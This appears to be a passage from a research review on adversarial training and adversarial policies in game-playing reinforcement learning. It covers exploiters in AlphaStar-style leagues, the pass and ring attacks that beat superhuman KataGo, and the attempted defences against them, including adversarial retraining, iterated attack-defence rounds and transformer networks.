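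In week-long tests against the copy of AlphaStar's league, the new exploiters clearly improved the relative population performance of the main agents, but only slightly improved that of the whole league. The final program also used hand-written rules about which units counter which, and a penalty that kept the main agent close to its version from the previous 12 hours. The penalty made the agent improve much faster. After 57 days, the main agent beat all of the 583 agents that the run had produced except a few recent exploiters. It also won 35 of 36 games against four strong human players. No player faced it more than 13 times, so the evaluations are weak evidence about what a determined opponent could learn to do.

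### Giving exploiters a direction

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, built a copy of AlphaStar and found that its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses. They suspected that searching freely over all strategies becomes too difficult once the main agent is strong. Their program, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a particular strategy to follow until their next reset. The strategies come from 193 descriptions of human games. Each description lists the first 20 buildings and units, along with other choices.

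At each reset, an exploiter takes one of three forms:

| Share of resets | Starting network | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Current main agent | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most often |
| 50% | Imitation network | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately |
| 20% | Imitation network | None, as in AlphaStar |

The first form of exploiter starts with everything the main agent has learned and looks for small mistakes in how it plays familiar strategies. The second explores strategies that the main agent has hardly learned to play. AlphaStar's reward for following a build order compares the full order with what the agent built, so an agent could score well by making the common units and skipping the crucial ones. ROA-Star counts only the correct items before the first mistake and pushes the agent towards the item it missed. On six rarely used strategies,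 agents with AlphaStar's reward never completed the build order correctly. With ROA-Star's method, agents that reached the last item built it correctly 50% to 80% of the time.

ROA-Star also learns to predict what the opponent is building out of sight, and it earns a reward for scouting that improves this prediction. Huang and colleagues compared it with their copy of AlphaStar after ten days of training with the same computing power:

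| Measure | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest win rate against any agent in either league | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate against both leagues | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The AlphaStar copy won 70% of its games on average but lost almost every game against at least one opponent. However, the copy used in the comparison was smaller than the original AlphaStar and trained for less time, and its lowest win rate was measured only against agents from the two leagues.

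Huang and colleagues then paid three professional players to face the fully trained ROA-Star 20 times each and encouraged them to look for weaknesses, a test that AlphaStar's developers had not run. The players could study recordings between games and had a week's break after the first ten. ROA-Star drew 10–10 with two of them and beat the third 12–8. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that beat it consistently.

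This is less reassuring because ROA-Star's win rate fell as the three players learned more about it. It led all three early on but finished level with two of them, so it must have lost more games than it won against each of those two after taking the lead. Twenty games are too few to tell whether its results would have levelled off or kept getting worse.

### Using the main agent's own estimates

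An exploiter normally learns only at the end of a game whether its strategy worked. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed up learning by telling it after every move how the main agent rates its own chances. The exploiter's reward is

R − αγ · max over b of Q(s′, b)

where R is the ordinary reward, s′ is the next position, and Q(s′, b) is the main agent's estimate of its own future reward if it chooses action b there. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and α sets the weight of the extra term, which disappears when the game ends. The exploiter therefore does better when it creates positions that the main agent considers bad for itself. Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant so that the extra term is never positive. Otherwise the exploiter might collect rewards by prolonging the game instead of winning it.

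The method was tested on For Honor, a sword-fighting video game, with a small league of main agents and main exploiters. An exploiter counted as successful if it won at least 85% of its games against the frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the league with the new reward produced 16 successful exploiters, against 13 with the ordinary reward. In a separate comparison of the best main agents from several leagues, the agent trained against the new exploiters won 80% of its duels with the agent from the ordinary league. It also won 66% and 70% against main agents from two leagues whose exploiters had earned extra reward for landing hits or avoiding them.

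The drawback is that the main agent's estimates may be wrong in the positions where it is weak. Suppose a win is worth 10 and a loss −10, as in For Honor, and the main agent values a position at 6 although a good opponent would win from it. With α = 0.01 and the constant included, the exploiter loses about 0.16 for entering this position, compared with 0.04 for one that the main agent values at −6. The reward for winning is much larger, so the exploiter can still learn the right strategy once it finds it, but the extra term discourages the exploration needed to find it.

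A test on Connect 4 illustrates the risk. The opponent looked only three moves ahead, so its estimates were often wrong. An exploiter that relied entirely on them ended with an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. But an exploiter that gave them a weight of 0.01 learned much faster than one with the ordinary reward. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term may change the exploiter's optimal strategy.

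In *Nash-DQN-Exploiter*, a method in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the exploiter plays against the main agent while both learn. The main agent plays the equilibrium strategy according to its own estimates, and the exploiter uses a separate network to choose its best reply. This leads the games into situations the main agent handles badly, which gives the main agent more practice in them.

### Attacking the finished agents

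Recent studies have trained new attackers against finished agents, which tests them more directly than matches within a league, with mixed results. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies six agents that share a resource, where one may try to take more than its share. The others can contest its claims, but doing so wastes some of the resource. The paper compares agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters with agents trained against one fixed opponent that always claims the resource. A newly trained free-rider gained between 1.20 and 1.51 against the agents trained with learned exploiters and between 1.90 and 2.24 against those trained with the fixed opponent, on a scale where a group with no protection scores 6. Learned exploiters helped most where contesting was most wasteful, because practice against an opponent that never changes did not teach the agents when to contest.

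Choosing past opponents by win rate, without exploiters, gave weaker results in Footsies. McDonald and colleagues compared this method with three others that train a single agent, including two versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents trained against past opponents had a positive average score against those from every other method. But when McDonald and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished agents, the agents trained against past opponents were not significantly harder to exploit than the PPO agents. Another method, EMAgnet, also beat both versions of PPO in direct matches, but attackers exploited it most consistently. Because they tuned the methods only roughly, McDonald and colleagues do not claim that any of them is better in general.

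*VGC-Bench* (2025) trained attackers against competitive Pokémon agents, using the highest-rated agent in each of four settings that differed in how many teams of Pokémon the agents had to handle. One of these agents had learned from human games and then improved through fictitious play. It won some matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships, although strong humans could adapt and beat it after enough games. The attackers also started from a network that imitated humans, but each trained against a single opponent that no longer learned. After 3 million training steps, each attacker won about 100% of its games.

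## Adversarial policies that beat superhuman Go programs

An exploiter in a league has limited time to find a weakness, and the main agent keeps learning in the meantime. When researchers attack a finished program, that program (the victim) no longer changes, and they can train the policy meant to beat it (the adversary) for as long as their budget allows. This amounts to one very long call to PSRO's learned oracle, with a single opponent instead of a mixture.

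### Winning by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that compete in simple sports. The victims had learned by playing old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The adversary controlled the other robot and could observe the victim's actions, but not the inside of its network. The adversary was rewarded only for winning and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim. Its training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

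In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker wins 47% of the time, while an adversarial blocker wins 86% without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

The runner's network receives the positions of the blocker's joints. To test whether these observations caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced them with fixed values, so that the runner could no longer see its opponent:

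| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner makes it worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary, so which runner is better depends on the opponent. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of their games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the falls.

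The method worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a robot loses if it falls over. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary beat two other victims only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to exploit when the adversary controls more of what they observe.

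These victims acted on a network's immediate output without looking ahead. One might expect a Go program that searches through thousands of positions before each move to detect such a trap.

### Training an adversary for KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its network on any position and see the output. KataGo's weights are also public, but the attack did not use them.

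The researchers recorded how much compute the adversary's training took as well as its win rate, since anyone could in principle beat KataGo by training a stronger program for longer. They also looked for players who lose to KataGo but beat the adversary, to show that the adversary had found a specific weakness.

The adversary learns through a modified version of KataGo's self-play training, in which it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trains only on the positions where it is about to move, because training on KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

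The tree search also changes. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it instead draws a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. On its own turns, the adversary uses the scoring formula from the first section, but leaves unfinished positions where KataGo is to move out of the counts and averages. It can therefore find moves that a good player would punish but KataGo would not.

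This prediction is accurate when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo does search, the adversary expects weaker replies than KataGo will actually make. 

A more accurate version of the adversary's search runs KataGo's full search at each position where KataGo is to move. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, one move would take about 2.5 million visits, so Wang and colleagues mostly used the version that needs less compute.

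The adversary's network starts with random weights, which encourages it to look for weaknesses instead of just learning to play Go well. At first it would almost always lose to a strong opponent and have very few wins to learn from, so Wang and colleagues began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a later version whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. One curriculum had 28 stages and required a 75% win rate to advance. It went through 11 versions without search, then gave the last version 2 visits and doubled the number at each stage up to 131,072. The adversary's network stayed small, and evaluating a position with it takes about 1/48 as much computation as with KataGo's.

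### The rules that matter

Go players take turns placing stones on the empty points of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty intersection surrounded only by its stones. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second, which rules out draws.

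Human players usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. Computer programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive. KataGo's version makes an exception for stones inside an area whose surrounding groups could not be captured even if their owner kept passing.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary claimed one corner and left a few scattered stones in the rest of the board, most of which it let KataGo surround. A human would consider those stones dead and KataGo the clear winner. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, which ended the game. The adversary scored its corner, but KataGo scored nothing for its large empty area because the adversary's scattered stones also bordered it.

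This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. KataGo made the losing pass in 247 of 250 sampled games. On average, KataGo predicted after its final move that it would win by 134.5 points, but it lost by 86.

The trick required little skill. A script that played random moves near the edge won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search. An older version of KataGo lost every game to a script that chose its moves completely at random.

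With even a little search, KataGo can detect the danger of passing. At 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of its games, or 88% when it used the more accurate model of KataGo's search. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with the better model, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the 2022 workshop paper, had reported in its abstract that the adversary won more than half of its games against a nearly superhuman KataGo. The figures above come from Wang and colleagues' later repeat of the tests, which used settings closer to those of real matches.

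Many Go players thought the pass attack relied on a technicality. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* pointed out that KataGo would have won the sample games under the rules humans use. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under several rule sets, including the experiment's, and that its network receives the current rules as an input. The option that makes KataGo pass early to please human opponents was also switched off, so the adversary did beat KataGo under the rules it was set up to play. But another commenter answered that KataGo's network is meant to be used with search, which fixes the problem. The pass attack is therefore good evidence of a gap in what the network had learned, though it reveals little about KataGo as people normally use it.

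Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule that kept KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory that it could not lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the rule was meant to stop new adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick.

The patch created a new weakness. Sometimes two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should pass. The patched program had to play there anyway. When Wang and colleagues started an adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, it learned to set up these positions. It beat the patched program but lost to the original. An adversary that started from random weights found a different weakness, so the starting point affected which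 one training uncovered.

### Capturing a ring of stones

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the entire ring. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, the adversary played so badly at the start that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. From move 20, the adversary built a small square of stones that appeared to be dead, and KataGo surrounded it. At move 74, the adversary began to enclose this ring from the outside, which took more than 100 moves. The ring was then trapped between the adversary's stones inside and outside it, and was running out of liberties.

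Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, lost the ring, and therefore lost the game.

Because the stones really are captured, this attack doesn't depend on how the players count dead stones. It also works against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Average winnings per game |
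|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

In the last column, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Each figure is an estimated lower bound on KataGo's exploitability at that setting, where the highest possible value is 1.

The drop from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be chance, so search helps. The difference between 82% and 72% may be due to chance, since the last two rows have only 50 games each. The setting with ten million visits also ran 1,024 searches in parallel, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than it would be if it examined the same number of visits one after another.

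Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. They linked ratings from matches between several programs and humans to get this figure, which assumes that the ratings are transitive. The cycle they discovered is a reason to be careful with that assumption, although KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents is not in doubt.

Training this adversary took 2,223 processor days, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Much of that was spent running KataGo's search, and the adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

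The games are rarely close. In the sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go* against KataGo with ten million visits, the adversary won by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has little left if the trap fails.

The pass attack became public in November 2022, and the ring attack was public by mid-December. Wang and colleagues published stronger versions and further tests in 2023. The win rates above are against the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating when they ran the main experiments, not later ones.

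### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

For most of a game that it loses to the adversary, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that it misjudges ring-shaped groups because it counts some of their liberties more than once. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information about liberties from all along the group. In a ring, that information may travel back to where it started. If the network cannot detect that it has already counted those liberties, it will judge the ring to be much safer than it is. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo gets little practice at judging them in self-play.

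Wang and colleagues tested whether the closed shape matters by comparing nearly identical boards. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring but leaves the best moves, the safety of every group and the likely winner the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluate the two boards very differently. Inside the network, the differences were small up to layer 25, then became large in a few parts of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same parts. This connects the error to the closed ring but does not prove that the network counts liberties twice.

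Search cannot easily correct the error because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It can reveal the danger only by following a line of play to the capture, and the network's probabilities steer it towards other moves. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that KataGo lost at a low search setting and 25 that it lost at ten million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake in the first set and 8.4 moves after it in the second, so the adversary used longer traps to beat deeper search.

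KataGo can need an enormous amount of search to escape. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. They also tested ten positions from games against an older adversary, in which KataGo had used 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

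The adversary also took a long time to learn traps this deep. After 220 million training steps, it could reliably beat KataGo without search, mostly by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, but it won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It adopted the ring attack at around 270 million steps and still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. The final version trained for 545 million steps. Stopping at 400 million would have wrongly suggested that search protects KataGo.

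### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so its predictions were often wrong for these opponents.

The other programs are more vulnerable than these low rates might suggest. A member of the team who is an expert Go player studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against the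 programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The attack also works under the rules that humans use. In the Online Go forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a player reported using it to beat a KataGo bot under Japanese rules, although the bot searched only 50 positions per move.

Finding the weakness took thousands of processor days and access to KataGo's network, but exploiting it requires neither. Someone could find such a weakness in a public program and exploit it in a private one.

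### Does non-transitivity disappear with skill?

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also let the public play against it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, roughly the level of a novice. Its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of human ones, but Wang and colleagues doubt a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

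This is hard to reconcile with the main claim of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. The paper describes a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of non-transitivity. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards the best play. In the simplest version, strategies are divided into layers, and every strategy beats all those in lower layers. Cycles can occur only within a layer, and the layers get smaller near the top.

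A strategy cannot be in a lower layer than one it beats. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so all three must be in the same layer. Anyone else who beats the adversary and loses to KataGo is also in that layer, so it stretches from fairly weak amateurs to the best professionals. There could still be small layers closer to perfect play, but KataGo is not in them, even though it is far stronger than any human.

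The paper also has a looser definition, since few games divide neatly into layers. It sorts strategies into clusters by repeatedly calculating equilibria, as simulation-free PSRO does to rank its policies, so the top cluster contains the strategies in the equilibrium of the whole game. Suppose the only players are KataGo, the adversary, a professional and an amateur. If the stronger player always wins, except that the adversary always beats KataGo, the equilibrium assigns a probability of one third each to KataGo, the adversary and the professional. The amateur falls into the next cluster.

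Adding thousands of weaker amateurs would leave the top cluster with three members, so the game would still look narrow at the top even though KataGo would lose every game to the adversary. Cluster size indicates how many strategies a player needs to mix, but not how badly any one of them can lose.

The evidence for the claim is also weaker at the highest skill levels than in the middle. The paper proves that Go contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player encodes its strategy in its first moves, and a fixed table then determines which player resigns. These strategies are not designed to play well. The proof therefore shows that the spinning top is wide at some skill level, but its narrowing near the best play remains a hypothesis.

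To test it, the researchers created about 1,000 agents per game and measured how they performed against one another. Their Go agents were standard search programs with different settings and random seeds. They played on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, and none had trained to beat another. The ring adversary wins only on boards of 12 × 12 or larger, where it has room to build the ring, so these tests could not have revealed its cycle. The researchers also found the shape among AlphaStar's players, which included trained exploiters, but they acknowledge that the way the league was trained influenced this result.

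*JiangJun* (2023) found more support in over 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), where non-transitivity was strongest at middle ratings. But game records contain only strategies that people have used, so a similar study of Go before 2022 would have included few if any ring attacks.

Strength and robustness aren't simply related across KataGo's own versions either. As the adversary became better at beating the final network, it won less often against a much weaker early version. That version tends to defend even when it doesn't need to, and these moves sometimes save the group by accident.

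Cycles may well become rarer as skill increases among players who are all trying to play well in general, but this offers little protection against an opponent trained to beat one particular player.

### Is Go a special case?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs' networks also have trouble with ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. KataGo avoids this problem by using hand-written code to work out ladders for its network. Both ladders and rings require the network to relate distant parts of the board, and many other games have no comparable shapes.

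However, the pass attack exploited an unrelated weakness in KataGo, and the robots fell over for reasons that have nothing to do with Go. New attackers also won nearly every game against the Pokémon agents described in the previous section, and Timbers and colleagues trained one that beat a copy of AlphaZero. These results show that KataGo is not the only program with such weaknesses. They do not show that every strong program has one, and the mixed results in sumo wrestling suggest that a search for one may find little.

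Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. Years of play against people who were not looking for a specific flaw had therefore provided little evidence that KataGo had none.

A contributor to the Online Go thread was more hopeful. Every attack so far had exploited a concept that people could name, such as passing or rings, so perhaps KataGo could learn these concepts one at a time until no obvious weaknesses remained. But after KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) described a new ring attack that still won 56% of games against the retrained program at 65,536 visits.

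## Defending Go programs and attacking them again

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on the kind of position it had been losing. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions that imitate the ring attack, so that KataGo would play both sides and learn which groups survive. They later added other ring positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

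After several hundred million training steps, the original adversary's win rate had fallen sharply. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* continued this contest for another year and tested two other defences: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. New adversaries found weaknesses in all three defences.

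### Training on known attacks

The table shows the attacks on KataGo's official networks. The compute column gives the total compute used to train each adversary, including the earlier versions it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the network it attacked.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Share of compute | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
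| December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Second ring attack | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Second ring attack | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attack relies on Go's superko rule rather than on rings. The rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids the move, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule, and a human could defend by not offering the stones.

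The researchers estimate that this KataGo network is already superhuman at 64 visits, so 512 visits is a demanding setting. However, the gift attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more deeply.

The gift adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. The two later ring adversaries in the table started from one that already used it. The starting point influenced which weakness the training found, as it did with the patched program in the previous section.

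In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the second ring attack to its training. By May, the second ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits, lost all 200 games in a new test.

The researchers then trained another ring adversary against the May network. Its rings are longer and larger than the original ones. Because it started from an existing ring adversary, it needed only 293 more processor days of training, less than 1% of the compute used to train the KataGo network. The researchers stopped while it was still improving because games against deeper search had come to require a lot of compute.

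Training on known attacks may still have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The second ring adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and none of the new ring attacks matched the original attack's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the researchers started with the KataGo network that the original adversary had beaten. In each round, they trained this network, the victim, against the latest adversary, then trained that adversary further against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

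| Round | Defence, processor days | Attack, processor days | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against. It rarely reached 100%, and with only four visits it often still lost. The attacks took 5,114 processor days in total, about 18 times as many as the defence.

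The adversaries also became harder to train. From the fifth round to the eighth, no adversary progressed beyond 64 visits, and those from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did especially poorly against victims that used 16 visits or more. These victims looked safe only because the adversaries trained against them were weak. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, could beat all the earlier victims even at high visit counts.

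It also beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits. The final victim had no chance to adapt because the researchers ran out of compute and ended with an attack.

They also trained two adversaries that had never played against the intermediate victims. The first started from the early version of the original adversary. It won 81% of its games against the final victim at 512 visits, with 5% of the victim's compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The second started from the finished original adversary and passed on its first few turns. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

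These results suggest that the defence increased the compute needed for attacks, but only against deeper search. At 256 visits, the first of these adversaries won more than 60% of its games after 500 processor days, sooner than the original adversary did against the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary eventually won almost every game, while the new one stopped improving at a 4% win rate.

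Such a plateau doesn't prove the victim is safe, since the original adversary also took a long time to learn to beat deep search. The ninth adversary's results confirm that there was an attack at high visits, though the two separate training runs failed to find it.

The defence also weakened the program in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo beat the final victim in 66% of games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, this gives a lower bound of 0.32 on the victim's exploitability at that setting. The ninth adversary's 59% win rate gives a lower bound of only 0.18. Its 42% win rate at 65,536 visits gives no positive bound, but it still shows a serious weakness, because a player that is generally so weak should almost never beat a program this strong.

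All nine adversaries used ring attacks, with differences that hardly matter to a human. For example, the second built a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth built a small diamond that the victim surrounded with a square. An amateur can defend against all of them by capturing the inner group before the adversary captures the ring. The victims learned to handle each version they met but did not learn this general defence.

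### How this differs from double oracle

Each side trained only against the other's latest version in the nine rounds, unlike in double oracle. New versions replaced old ones, so the process produced a single program instead of a mixture. This is close to iterated best response, which can cycle in a non-transitive game.

KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent games, which prevented some forgetting because the victim's window happened to be large enough to include games from all the earlier rounds. Each victim therefore kept learning from games against old adversaries, somewhat as in fictitious play. But an old adversary's influence depended on how many of its games were in the window, not on an equilibrium of the restricted game.

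The adversaries had no such memory, because each round's games left their window during the next round. They could still usually beat the older victims.

The victims and adversaries showed little sign of cycling. With enough search, new victims generally beat all the old adversaries, and new adversaries generally beat all the old victims. The same happens in the bigger-number game, where this steady progress leaves exploitability high until the end. Mixing the victims from different rounds would probably have given little protection against the ninth adversary, because it could beat each of them. Double oracle might therefore also have needed many more than nine rounds.

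### Replacing the network

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of neural network. KataGo and the other programs that lost to ring attacks probably all used convolutional networks, in which most layers combine information only from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups.

The researchers instead trained a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and can relate any patch to any other within a single layer. It learned entirely from self-play, using 563 processor days. Based on *Adversarial policies in Go*, they estimate it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

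The original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without further training. After another 409 processor days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits.

Including the original adversary's training, this attack used 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer it targeted. But the weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program became stronger.

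For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, so the attack does not depend on a flaw specific to transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

A network that combines the two designs has also done better against the original attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million games by strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other used transformer blocks for three of its ten blocks. Both played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, with 30 games per position. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games,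 and the mixed network lost 24%.

However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. The pure transformer had also looked fairly safe against the original adversary, but further training raised the attacker's win rate from 2.5% to 78%, even though the victim searched more deeply. The 24% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

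KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. Its training website announced the first official release that supports them on 29 July 2026, and the first transformer networks joined the main training run on 25 August. KataGo's strongest rated network is now a transformer. The announcements report gains in strength and efficiency but include no results against ring attacks. The earlier transformer was trained with far less compute than KataGo's main run and without hand-written ring positions, so its defeat doesn't establish how vulnerable the new networks are.

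### Possible causes

With convolutional networks ruled out as the only cause, the researchers consider self-play a likely explanation. A program that always faces an equally strong copy of itself may have little reason to explore unusual positions, and it can settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. The researchers also acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally.

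The results of Ju and colleagues suggest that the weakness can arise without self-play. Their convolutional network learned only from human games, yet it often misjudged whether rings would survive. It was much weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses may have been ordinary mistakes. But rings are rare in both human games and self-play games, which could explain the errors.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, also points to rare training examples in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Go players can judge whether an eye is real by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent controls. This rule of thumb usually works, but it can fail when a group loops back on itself, so a group that seems to have two false eyes may be alive. Wu thinks that networks learn similar shortcuts from ordinary groups and wrongly apply them to ring-shaped groups.

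Wu also mentions that KataGo's network has long had components that combine information from the whole board within a single layer. A lack of long-range information therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The network also has to learn how to use that information on rings.

According to Wu, adding examples by hand has taught KataGo to judge the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but the underlying problem is unsolved. Fights between groups differ in how many liberties the groups have, which liberties they share, how big their eyes are and whether other groups are involved. These details combine in so many ways that some large ring will probably still cause an error. People can often learn the general idea from a few examples, but networks seem to need examples of most of the combinations.

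KataGo usually learned to stop the attacks in its training data, then lost to a new variant. More examples helped, but even nine rounds of training did not give KataGo varied enough examples to learn a defence that worked against all rings.

### Training against many opponents

If the problem is too little variety, training against a larger set of opponents might help. The researchers suggest PSRO, which could discover ring attacks during training and teach the program to handle them. Another candidate is DeepNash, a program that learned to play the board game Stratego by approximating a Nash equilibrium. They tested neither method on Go.

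*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested a simpler version of the idea on two small games. Czempin and Gleave trained one main agent against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The main agent and its opponents took turns learning, and each trained for 25 million steps, so the method needed n + 1 times as much training as the main agent alone. Czempin and Gleave then trained new attackers against the finished agents for up to 50 million steps.

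In laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore agents from ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many to outscore an agent that had trained with 80 opponents. But this defence used 80 times as much extra compute, and attackers that kept training eventually outscored the population-trained agents on average. With more training, attackers' average results against the self-play agents got worse. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play agents was less stable. Some of those agents were also hard to exploit from the start.

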